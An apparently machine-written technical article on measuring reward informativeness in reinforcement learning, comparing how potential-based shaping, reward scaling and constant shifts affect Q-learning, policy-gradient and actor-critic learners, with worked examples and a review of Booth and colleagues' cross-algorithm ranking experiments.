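# Learner-specific and learner-agnostic measures of reward informativeness

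## What a score of reward informativeness is meant to rank

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and it determines what counts as good behaviour. Many different reward functions define the same behaviour as good, so an agent that trains long enough on any of them ends up doing the task equally well. However, the training time needed can differ greatly between them. The informativeness of a reward is how quickly a learner improves at the task when it trains on that reward.

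Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring how informative a reward is. Some use only the reward and the environment, so a reward gets the same score whichever agent learns from it. Others also use the agent's current behaviour, its learning method, or both. Researchers disagree over whether a score that doesn't depend on the learner can rank rewards correctly for every learner.

### States, policies and values

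*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) uses a small navigation task called ROOM. An agent moves through a grid divided by walls into four connected rooms and has to find a goal cell in the top-right corner. It can move up, left, down or right, but with probability 0.05 the environment carries out a different move from the one the agent chose. Moving right from the goal cell earns a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other move earns 0. The environment resets after 30 steps.

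ROOM is a Markov decision process, the standard model of such tasks. It consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, here 0.95. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until it arrives.

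A policy's value V(s) is the expected return from following it from state s onwards. Its Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average action in that state.

If we ignore the random slips and the time limit, an optimal policy starting four moves from the goal cell earns its 10 after four moves, so the starting cell's value is 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.145. A first step in the wrong direction adds two moves, so its Q-value is 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.351 and its advantage is −0.794. A step along the shortest route has advantage 0 because it is optimal. For an agent that still wanders at random, the same cell under the same reward has a much lower value, and the steps from it have different advantages.

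### Three kinds of learner

A learner, in what follows, is an algorithm together with its settings and its starting policy or starting values.

Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. After a move from s to s' with reward r, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

α is a step size, the maximum is over the actions a' available in s', and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. In ROOM, a table that starts at zero stays at zero until the agent first makes the rewarded move, which changes a single entry. The entry for stepping into the goal cell changes only the next time the agent makes that step. Nonzero values then spread backwards from the goal, cell by cell.

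Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly. The basic one, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then, for each action a that the agent took in a state s, makes the update

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more probable in state s. The baseline b, for instance a running average of returns, reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. If b is the value of the state, G − b estimates the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) refines this method by training a second network, the critic, to estimate values and by limiting how far one update can move the policy. If f is the new probability of an action divided by the old one and Â is the action's estimated advantage, PPO maximises the smaller of f·Â and the same product with f clipped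 to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Language-model fine-tuning uses the same machinery on a different sort of task. PPO normally treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for something simpler: the prompt x is the state, the whole output y is one action, and the episode is over. Their reason is that only the finished output has a real reward. It comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of outputs, with a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point π_ref:

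R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

In their tests, plain policy-gradient updates beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several outputs for one prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each output's baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, also compares outputs within a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a formula in which GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic.

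Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). Ignoring the penalty, RLOO multiplies the gradient of the right answer by 1 and that of each wrong one by −1/3. For GRPO, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the weights are 1.73 and −0.58. With one right answer among eight, RLOO's weight for it is still 1, while GRPO's rises to 2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage larger when rewards vary little. So two closely related update rules use identical rewards differently. If all the answers are wrong, both rules give every answer a weight of 0, which is one reason for the interest in reward variance, the spread of rewards over a model's own outputs.

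### The right behaviour, and the speed of learning it

The true reward is the measure someone uses to judge the trained agent. The training reward is what the agent receives while it learns, and it can differ from the true reward. For example, a designer could give the ROOM agent small rewards for passing between rooms but still judge it by whether it reaches the goal.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) arranges the theory around two questions: whether a solution to the altered task still solves the original one, and whether the altered task is easier to solve. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) calls these properties invariance and informativeness. In a well-known failure of invariance, published by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, an agent rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride a bicycle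 in circles and keep collecting the reward. Learning this behaviour quickly has no merit, because it doesn't solve the original task.

Theorists have made much more progress on invariance than on informativeness. Bahrpeyma finds that the question of invariance has established answers under stated conditions, while the question of informativeness has only partial answers tied to particular constructions. Devidze counts the difficulty of quantifying informativeness among the main obstacles to reward design.

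To look at speed alone, one needs to vary the reward while the optimal policies stay put. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does this, trivially. The standard tool is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Over an episode of T steps the discounted additions come to

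γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy. The other term shrinks to nothing in an endless task with bounded Φ. In a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to zero at the terminal states, since otherwise the leftover would depend on where the agent stopped. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same constant, and the order of the policies does not change. Going round in circles cannot raise the total. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other kind of addition may make a wrong policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

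The guarantee covers where learning should end up, not how fast it gets there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed can vary with the choice of potential, and ROOM shows how widely. Let Φ be the optimal value of each cell. Four moves from the goal, a step along the shortest route now earns 0.95 × 8.574 − 8.145 = 0, and a step the wrong way earns 0.95 × 7.738 − 8.145 = −0.794. These are exactly the advantages given earlier. A single move now gives the agent a comparison that the original reward yields only after whole trips to the goal, though the designer must already have solved the task to write down this Φ. If the sign of Φ is reversed, the wrong step earns +0.794 and the right one still earns 0, but the optimal policies stay the same. Rewards with the same optimal policies can therefore range from very helpful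 to actively misleading, and an informativeness score is meant to rank them.

Shaping also shows why a learner's initial Q-values have to count as part of the learner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but whose Q-values are initialized to the potential.

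### What a score takes as input

The proposed scores differ in what someone must have in hand to compute them.

| Input besides the reward and environment | What the computation involves | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Properties of the task itself | Learner-agnostic |
| A stand-in explorer | The experience of a fixed policy, such as random moves | Learner-agnostic |
| The learner's current policy | How the reward separates the actions this agent now takes | Learner-specific |
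| The current policy and the update rule | An update on the reward, then a test of the new policy | Learner-specific |
| The whole learner | A full training run, then a test | Learner-specific |

The criterion I_L, from Devidze and colleagues, is a clear example of a score that needs both the learner's policy and its update rule. It applies the learning algorithm L to the learner's current parameters with the candidate reward, then evaluates the resulting policy under the true reward, using a target policy (a good or optimal policy that a teacher uses as a reference). Devidze and colleagues list as drawbacks that I_L requires access to L and "potentially expensive policy updates". From I_L they derive I_h, which takes less computation and needs the current policy but no update.

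A full training run is the reference standard for all of these scores, because informativeness describes how such runs go and the other scores only predict it. In the ROOM experiments, Devidze and colleagues trained agents on each designed reward, tested them throughout on the original one, and averaged over 40 runs. A run produces a curve, which has to be reduced to a single number to rank rewards. In his thesis, Devidze counts the episodes an agent needs to reach a set percentage of the total expected reward. Someone with a fixed budget might prefer to compare performance when the budget runs out. A reward that leads to fast early learning and then an early plateau could rank first by one measure and last by the other.

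Comparing ten candidate rewards at 40 full runs each takes 400 runs for one learner. That takes little compute on a small grid, but more than most people have for a language model. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO alone typically keeps up to four models in memory at once (the one in training, the reference copy, the critic and the reward model). The result also comes too late, after the training that a better reward was supposed to shorten. It would still be useful if it carried over to the next learner, but whether it does is disputed.

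### One score gives one ranking

Suppose a Q-learner improves fastest on reward A, then B, then C, then D, while for a policy-gradient learner the order is B, A, D, C. A learner-agnostic score puts the four rewards in a single order, so whichever of A and B it places higher, it is wrong for one of the learners. The same is true of C and D. Changing the formula can't fix this, because the correct order depends on the learner.

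Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four rewards make six pairs. The two learners' rankings agree on four (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D) and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

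Disagreement between the learners limits how well any single score can agree with both. Ignoring ties, the score is wrong for exactly one learner on each pair they order differently, so its total errors across both learners are at least the number of such pairs. Its average agreement with the two learners, measured by τ, is therefore at most (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the learners' agreement with each other. In the example, this limit is 0.67. A score that copies the Q-learner's order reaches it, with agreement of 1 for the Q-learner and 0.33 for the other learner. The compromise order A, B, D, C also reaches it, with 0.67 for each.

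The ceiling matters little if learners mostly agree. With a τ of 0.9 between them, a single score could still average 0.95. A score that falls well short of its ceiling has faults that disagreement among learners does not explain. Kendall's τ counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, although a designer who wants only the best reward cares mainly about the top. Training is also noisy, so two batches of runs with the same learner may produce different rankings.

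A learner-specific score can avoid the limit because it may rank rewards differently for each learner. But it has to be recomputed for every learner, and again whenever the policy has changed enough to matter. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much the rankings differ between real algorithms, and the only way to find out is to train several of them on the same rewards.

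## How one reward acts differently on value learners and policy-gradient learners

The update rules alone show that the same rewards can rank differently for two learners, and a task small enough to solve by hand shows why.

### A chain of three states

Three states, s1, s2 and s3, lie in a row, followed by a goal that ends the episode. In each state the agent can move one place right or stay. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal values V* of the three states are therefore 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

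A Q-learner starts with a table of zeros and a step size α of 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. In the first episode, only the last move changes the table, setting Q(s3, right) to 1. In the second episode Q(s2, right) becomes 0.9, and in the third Q(s1, right) becomes 0.81. As in ROOM, values spread backwards from the goal. In this chain they spread by one state per episode, so a chain of 50 states takes 50 episodes. With a smaller α, the entries become nonzero in the same order but start smaller. For α = 0.1, their first nonzero values are 0.1, 0.009 and 0.00081.

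Now add potential-based shaping with Φ = V* and Φ(goal) = 0.

| State | Shaped reward for "right" | Shaped reward for "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| s2 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| s3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |

The Q-learner can now learn before it reaches the goal. Choosing "stay" once in a state pushes the Q-value of that action below 0, while the Q-value of "right" remains at 0, which is already correct. A greedy agent wastes at most three moves before its choices are optimal in every state. Planning depth is the number of future rewards a learner takes into account when it compares actions. The shaped chain needs a depth of 1, while the original chain needs a depth of 3 from s1.

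### What a policy gradient does with the same shaping

REINFORCE weights each action by the full return that followed it, not by a single reward. With shaping, the potentials of the later states cancel, and the return from step t becomes

G_t − Φ(s_t)

The agent is already in s_t when it picks its action, so Φ(s_t) is the same number whichever action it picks. This makes the potential a baseline, and a baseline drops out of the expected update because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

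Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove this for policy gradients in general. An argument from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, leads to the same conclusion. Shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged.

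If the agent chooses each of its two actions with equal probability in every state of the chain, going right from s1 is worth 0.6694 on average and staying is worth 0.5477. After shaping, these values become −0.1406 and −0.2623. The difference is 0.1217 in both cases, and the policy update depends on this difference.

Shaping can change only the noise in the gradient estimate, and it can raise or lower it. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter in s1, the log-odds of going right, and the gradient is estimated from the agent's first action there. For the coin-flipping agent, the estimate averages 0.0304 with or without shaping, and shaping cuts its variance from 0.096 to 0.014. For an agent that goes right only 10% of the time in every state, the average is 0.0106 either way, but shaping raises the variance nearly fivefold, from 0.0074 to 0.0354. The potential of 0.81 is fairly close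 to the coin-flipper's average return from s1 (0.61) and far above the other agent's (0.12). Gupta and colleagues show that in one-step episodes, the variance rises if Φ is positive and more than twice the reward of every action. They say this is common when the potential is set to the optimal values and the starting policy is mediocre.

The potential that lets a Q-learner solve the chain almost at once can slow REINFORCE early in training, when the policy is poor. The two REINFORCE agents compared here differ only in their policies, so a score based on the algorithm alone would be wrong for one of them.

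If a policy-gradient learner uses a baseline, shaping can help or hurt it only while that baseline is inaccurate. An accurate baseline for the shaped task is V(s) − Φ(s), and subtracting it from the shaped return G_t − Φ(s) leaves G_t − V(s), the same as without shaping.

The same algebra holds for language models. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover a reward for every token from a model fine-tuned on example answers. They show that, under their assumptions, the log-probability of a token equals an underlying reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, which is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. REINFORCE therefore has the same expected gradient whether the log-probabilities or the underlying reward serve as its reward. But Li and colleagues warn that a critic of the kind PPO trains would find the shaped returns hard to fit, because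 they are much larger in magnitude for early tokens than for late ones.

### Actor-critic methods lie in between

An actor-critic method adjusts a policy as REINFORCE does, but it also trains a critic and lets the critic's estimates stand in for some of the future rewards. This substitution, called bootstrapping, is also what Q-learning does when it uses the best entry of the next state. Schulman and colleagues control the amount of bootstrapping with a number λ between 0 and 1. Their advantage estimate is

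Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

When λ = 1, the sum equals the full return minus V(s_t), and errors in the critic cause no bias. When λ = 0, the sum includes only the next reward and the critic's two estimates, so it is biased unless the critic is correct.

Suppose a critic in the chain starts at zero. From s1, the agent can either go right or stay once, and in both cases it then takes the shortest route to the goal. The true values of these two choices differ by 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081.

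| λ | Estimated difference, original reward | Estimated difference, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.081 |

At λ = 0, the untrained learner cannot distinguish the two actions under the original reward, and shaping fully corrects this, as it does for the Q-learner. At λ = 0.5, the original reward already separates the actions, though by too much. At λ = 1, shaping adds nothing to the comparison. This is because substituting the shaped reward into δ_t has the same effect as adding Φ to the critic in the unshaped δ_t. Shaping therefore gives the learner a better critic at the start of training, and λ determines how much the learner relies on that critic. Shaping does not help an actor-critic method whose critic has already learned the values.

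### Starting values

For Q-learning, the corresponding result is Wiewiora's 2003 equivalence. Let one learner start from a table Q₀ and receive shaping rewards. Let a second learner start from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receive none. On the same experience, the first learner's error term is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

The second learner gets γΦ(s') from its table entries for s' and −Φ(s) from its entry for s, so its error term is the same. By induction, the two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choices depend only on differences between action values, so both learners choose their next action with the same probabilities. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from successive estimates.

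*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict" because the proof fixes the sequence of samples. This objection is weak for tabular learners with the usual exploration rules. Both learners choose actions with the same probabilities at every step, so they have the same distribution of experience and their learning curves agree on average. The equivalence is harder to apply to a neural network, which cannot easily start at an arbitrary Φ. It also breaks when the potential changes during training, though the guarantee about optimal policies still holds. The paper adds that some forms of shaping provably speed up learners that build a model of the environment.

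A shaping reward therefore helps a Q-learner only if it improves the learner's current Q-table. A greedy Q-learner that starts with the correct values for the chain (0.81, 0.9 and 1 for going right, and 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9 for staying) acts optimally without training. With the shaping reward on and α = 1, going right from s3 gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so that entry drops from 1 to 0, while the entry for staying is still 0.9. In the next episode the agent stays in s3 seven times before the entry for staying falls below zero. The shaping reward makes this learner worse, although it saved the learner that started with a table of zeros two extra trips to the goal.

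The general level of the table's starting values matters even when they encode no knowledge of the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* derives a test for a table in which every entry starts at Q_init. The first update between two non-terminal states raises an entry if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init and lowers it if the reward is smaller. On the shaped chain, any start between −0.81 and 0 gives the correct first update for both actions, raising the entry for going right and lowering the entry for staying. From a start of −1, the first "stay" in s1 raises that entry to −0.981. The agent then prefers staying and tries the other action only through a random exploratory move. From a start of +1, trying either action lowers its entry, and the agent needs repeated trials to bring both entries down.

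The paper's experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, also with Φ = V*, shows this in training. With initial Q-values of −1 or 1, the Q-learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. With initial values of 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to settle, because actions it had never tried were tied with the optimal ones. A fourth initial value, printed as 0.01, removed this problem. The paper attributes this to pessimism about the optimal actions, which would fit −0.01 better.

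All of these equivalences require the potential to be zero at final states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a case with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ (the state before them has potential 0), so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to prefer the state that earns 0. For a policy gradient, the leftover potential of the final state depends on the agent's actions, so it is no longer a baseline. Grześ points out that a step limit also creates final states, so the potential has to be zero in whatever state the agent occupies when time runs out, although the same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

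### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policies, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* notes. The effect of this scaling on learning speed depends on the update rule.

For tabular Q-learning from zero there is no effect. If every entry is c times its former value and the reward is cr, the update gives

cQ(s,a) + α [ cr + γ max cQ(s',a') − cQ(s,a) ]

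which is c times the old result. The order of the actions never changes, so an ε-greedy agent with the same random numbers makes the same moves throughout. This depends on the zero start. With other starting values, multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing the starting values by c, and a table that was far too optimistic may become only slightly so. It also depends on the exploration rule. Softmax exploration picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so a gap of 0.1 between two actions gives the better one a probability of 52.5%. After multiplication by 10 the gap is 1 and the probability is 73.1%.

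Multiplying the reward by c multiplies a plain policy-gradient step by c, because the return and any baseline computed from returns both grow by that factor. Multiplying the reward by 10 therefore has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 10, which may speed up learning or make it fail. Adam, the optimiser that Li and colleagues use, removes most of this effect by dividing each step by a running measure of the gradient's size. Normalising advantages, as in GRPO, removes it before the optimiser step, because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

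Changing c affects REINFORCE with a fixed step size but not the zero-start Q-learner. A learner-agnostic score will therefore be wrong about the effect of c on one of them, whether the score rises with c or doesn't depend on it.

In a footnote, *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) limits the invariance of the optimal policy to "un-regularized" Q-learning. This limit matters for language models because their training includes a drift penalty. If a developer multiplies the reward model's output by c without changing the penalty weight β, the optimal policy is the same as for the original reward with a weight of β/c. The scaling therefore affects the final policy as well as the speed of learning.

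### Adding a constant

Adding a constant b to every reward in a task that never ends raises every policy's return from every state by b/(1 − γ), so the optimal policies don't change. This is also shaping with the constant potential b/(γ − 1). By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learner therefore behaves as though its initial Q-values were lower by b/(1 − γ). *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) builds on this fact. A positive b makes the learner conservative, because untried actions look worse than those it has tried, and a negative b makes it curious for the opposite reason. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) draws on the same account of exploration. For a policy-gradient learner, the constant acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged.

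If episodes can end at different times, the constant changes the task itself, for both value learners and policy-gradient learners. On the chain, an agent that stays forever collects b/(1 − γ) = 10b, while one that goes right from s3 collects 1 + b. Once b exceeds 1/9, the optimal policy is never to reach the goal. Below that threshold the optimal policy stays the same, but the advantage of the optimal action shrinks. At b = 0.1, the optimal Q-values of the two actions in s3 are 1.1 and 1.09, a gap of 0.01 instead of the original 0.1.

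*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping* avoids the problem by shifting the potential instead of the reward and leaving the potential of final states at zero. In a grid task with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95, it trained Q-learners from starting values of −1, 0 and 1 under several shifts b. For each starting value, only the shift b = (1 − γ)Q_init led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The three learners differed only in their starting value, but the best of these rewards was different for each. A policy gradient on full returns would have the same expected update under all of these rewards.

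The shift has a drawback when the reward is −1 per step. With initial values of 0, the matching shift is b = 1, which lowers every non-final potential by 20. The agent gets the 20 back when it enters any final state, but also when it runs out of time. In some runs it learned very quickly, and in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Tests with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, showed effects in the direction the theory predicts. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock its way out of a valley with a reward of −1 per step, the shift of 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the reward is 1 for every step that a pole stays upright, positive shifts kept performance near zero.

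A reward of −1 per step also affects the two families of learners differently. Gupta and colleagues use it as their example of a reward that is frequent but uninformative, since it does not indicate where the goal is. This is true for a policy-gradient learner that has never reached the goal, because every episode runs to the time limit with the same return and there is nothing to reinforce. But a Q-learner whose values start at zero explores the state space systematically, because the value of each action it tries falls below the values of those it has not tried. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that a Q-learner with starting values below the optimal ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time.

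In language-model training, the effect of adding a constant to the reward depends on whether it applies to the whole output or to each token. If the whole output is one action, adding 5 to every reward changes nothing for RLOO or GRPO, because their baselines also rise by 5. If each token gets its own reward, adding a positive constant to each one favors longer outputs. Li and colleagues use log-probabilities as token rewards. These are never positive, so each further token can only lower the total, and the model learns to stop early. If tokens average −1, an output of 10 tokens scores −10 and one of 50 tokens scores −50, whatever their quality. Adding 1 per token would put both at 0. Li and colleagues instead subtract the log-probability that a half-trained copy of the model assigns to the same token, so a token gets a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely.

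## Experiments that train several algorithms on the same rewards

The three-state chain shows that two learners can rank the same rewards differently, but not how often this happens with rewards that people actually write. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this by training several learners on the same lists of rewards and comparing the rankings.

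### The Hungry Thirsty task

The test uses the Hungry Thirsty task, on a 6-by-6 grid with some impassable walls. Food and water are in two randomly chosen corners, 5 to 16 steps apart. In each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it ends hunger for a single step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 per step. The true reward is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent goes to the water when it is thirsty and to the food otherwise.

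Every training reward consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Making b larger than a encourages the agent to drink, which it must do before it can eat. Unlike potential-based shaping, this can change the optimal policy. One expert's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], works when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, an agent maximizes this reward by staying hungry but not thirsty, which earns it 0.5 per step.

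A reward's score is the total true reward that agents collect over all training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Agents that learn sooner collect more, so the score reflects learning speed as well as the final policy.

Booth and colleagues used two lists of rewards. For the first, they took each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained tabular Q-learning on these for 2,000 episodes, with different discount factors γ and step sizes α. The second list has 107 rewards that experts wrote during a study, all of which define the right task at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on this list for 5,000 episodes each: tabular Q-learning, PPO, A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO) and DDQN (double deep Q-network, a variant of DQN). Training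 one of the neural-network agents took 3 to 11 minutes, so the longer list was impractical for them.

### How far the rankings agree

Booth and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. The last column gives the share of reward pairs that both learners put in the same order, which is (1 + τ)/2. Two unrelated rankings would agree on half the pairs.

| Learners | Rewards | τ | p-value | Pairs in the same order |
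|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 56.5% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 0.62 | 48% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 46% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 0.87 | 49.5% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | < 0.01 | 53.5% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 52% |
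| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | < 0.01 | 56% |
| Q-learning, α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | < 0.01 | 55.5% |

The p-values test whether the two rankings are unrelated. With 107 rewards, two unrelated rankings typically produce a τ within about 0.07 of zero, so most of the six comparisons between algorithms cannot distinguish slight agreement from none. They do rule out strong agreement. With 5,196 rewards the typical chance value is only about 0.01, so the agreement between settings of Q-learning is real but very small. (By this reckoning a τ of 0.04 should have a p-value far below the printed 0.07.)

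The highest value is for PPO and A2C, which both adjust a policy using a critic. They also share the same best reward, which is the true reward [0, 0, 1, 1] without shaping. In each of the other five pairs, the two algorithms have different best rewards. DDQN and tabular Q-learning also belong to the same family, since both learn action values, but their rankings are unrelated.

The scale of the rewards may explain some of that. Multiplying a reward by a constant makes no difference to a Q-table that starts at zero, but it can disrupt the training of a neural network. The experts' rewards vary a lot in scale, up to [−100, −55, 50, 100]. The paper's appendix highlights the nine rewards with the largest gaps between DDQN and tabular Q-learning, and seven of them contain a value of 8 or more. Rescaling every reward to a common range before training might narrow the gap between these two learners.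 It would narrow the gap between PPO and DDQN less, because none of the nine rewards with the largest gaps between those two contains a value above 1.

One of those nine is [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. With DDQN it scored 232,055, or about 46 steps without hunger per 200-step episode. With A2C it scored 107, or about one step without hunger every 47 episodes. Under this reward, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty earns about 0.17 per step. A2C may have scored so low because it converged on this behavior before learning the value of eating.

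Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 more runs. The 90% interval for the mean was 94,790 to 182,944 with DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 with A2C. (The method used to calculate these intervals allows negative values, although the true reward can't be negative.) The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is real. But the gap between their midpoints, about 139,000 and 15,000, is roughly half as large as the gap in the first ten runs. Some shrinkage was likely because this reward had stood out for its extreme difference in those runs.

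### The ceiling on a single score

As the example with rewards A to D showed, a single score's average τ with two learners is at most (1 + τ)/2, where the τ in the formula is the learners' agreement with each other. This is the triangle inequality for the Kendall distance, the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The last column of the table therefore also gives the ceiling for each pair of learners. A single score can average at most 0.625 for PPO and A2C, and 0.46 for A2C and Q-learning.

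Booth and colleagues don't calculate a ceiling, so the figures here are derived from their results. Averaging the ceilings for all six pairs of algorithms gives a ceiling for a single score used for all four. The six τ values average about 0.03, so a single score can average at most about 0.52. This limit is approximate because the published values are τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties.

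The true limit is probably below 0.52, which is reachable only if the four algorithms never split two against two over which of two rewards is better. If their rankings were unrelated, they would split that way on three pairs in eight, and a score that followed the majority on the rest would average at most 0.375. A score that copied PPO's ranking exactly would average 0.34, with 1 for PPO, 0.25 for A2C, 0.13 for Q-learning and −0.04 for DDQN. The best possible score for these rewards therefore averages between 0.34 and 0.52, so it would order between 67% and 76% of reward pairs correctly for the average learner (guessing gets 50%).

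### How much of the disagreement is noise

This analysis assumes that the measured rankings are accurate. Noise in training lowers τ even between learners that respond to rewards in exactly the same way. Hungry Thirsty has 12 possible layouts of food and water, some much harder than others, and ten runs cannot cover them all. Unless every reward is tested on the same layouts, some rewards will score higher because their agents had shorter distances to walk.

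Booth and colleagues ran 1,000 more trials with the top three rewards for each setting of Q-learning. In 16 of 18 comparisons, a setting's best reward beat a rival from another setting. The two exceptions in the appendix both involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.8 it averaged about 107,000, while the reward that had won there over ten runs averaged 88,000. At γ = 0.5 it was about level with that setting's winner. So this reward did at least as well as the original winner at all three discount factors. The different winners in the first round came largely from picking the highest of 5,196 noisy averages.

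Changing the step size had a more robust effect. At α = 0.25, the same reward averaged about 54,000 over 1,000 runs, compared with 77,000 for the top reward at that setting. Repeats also confirmed that individual rewards can score very differently when γ changes. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] scored between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Because Booth and colleagues chose these rewards for their extreme differences, the repeats show that such reversals exist but not that they are common.

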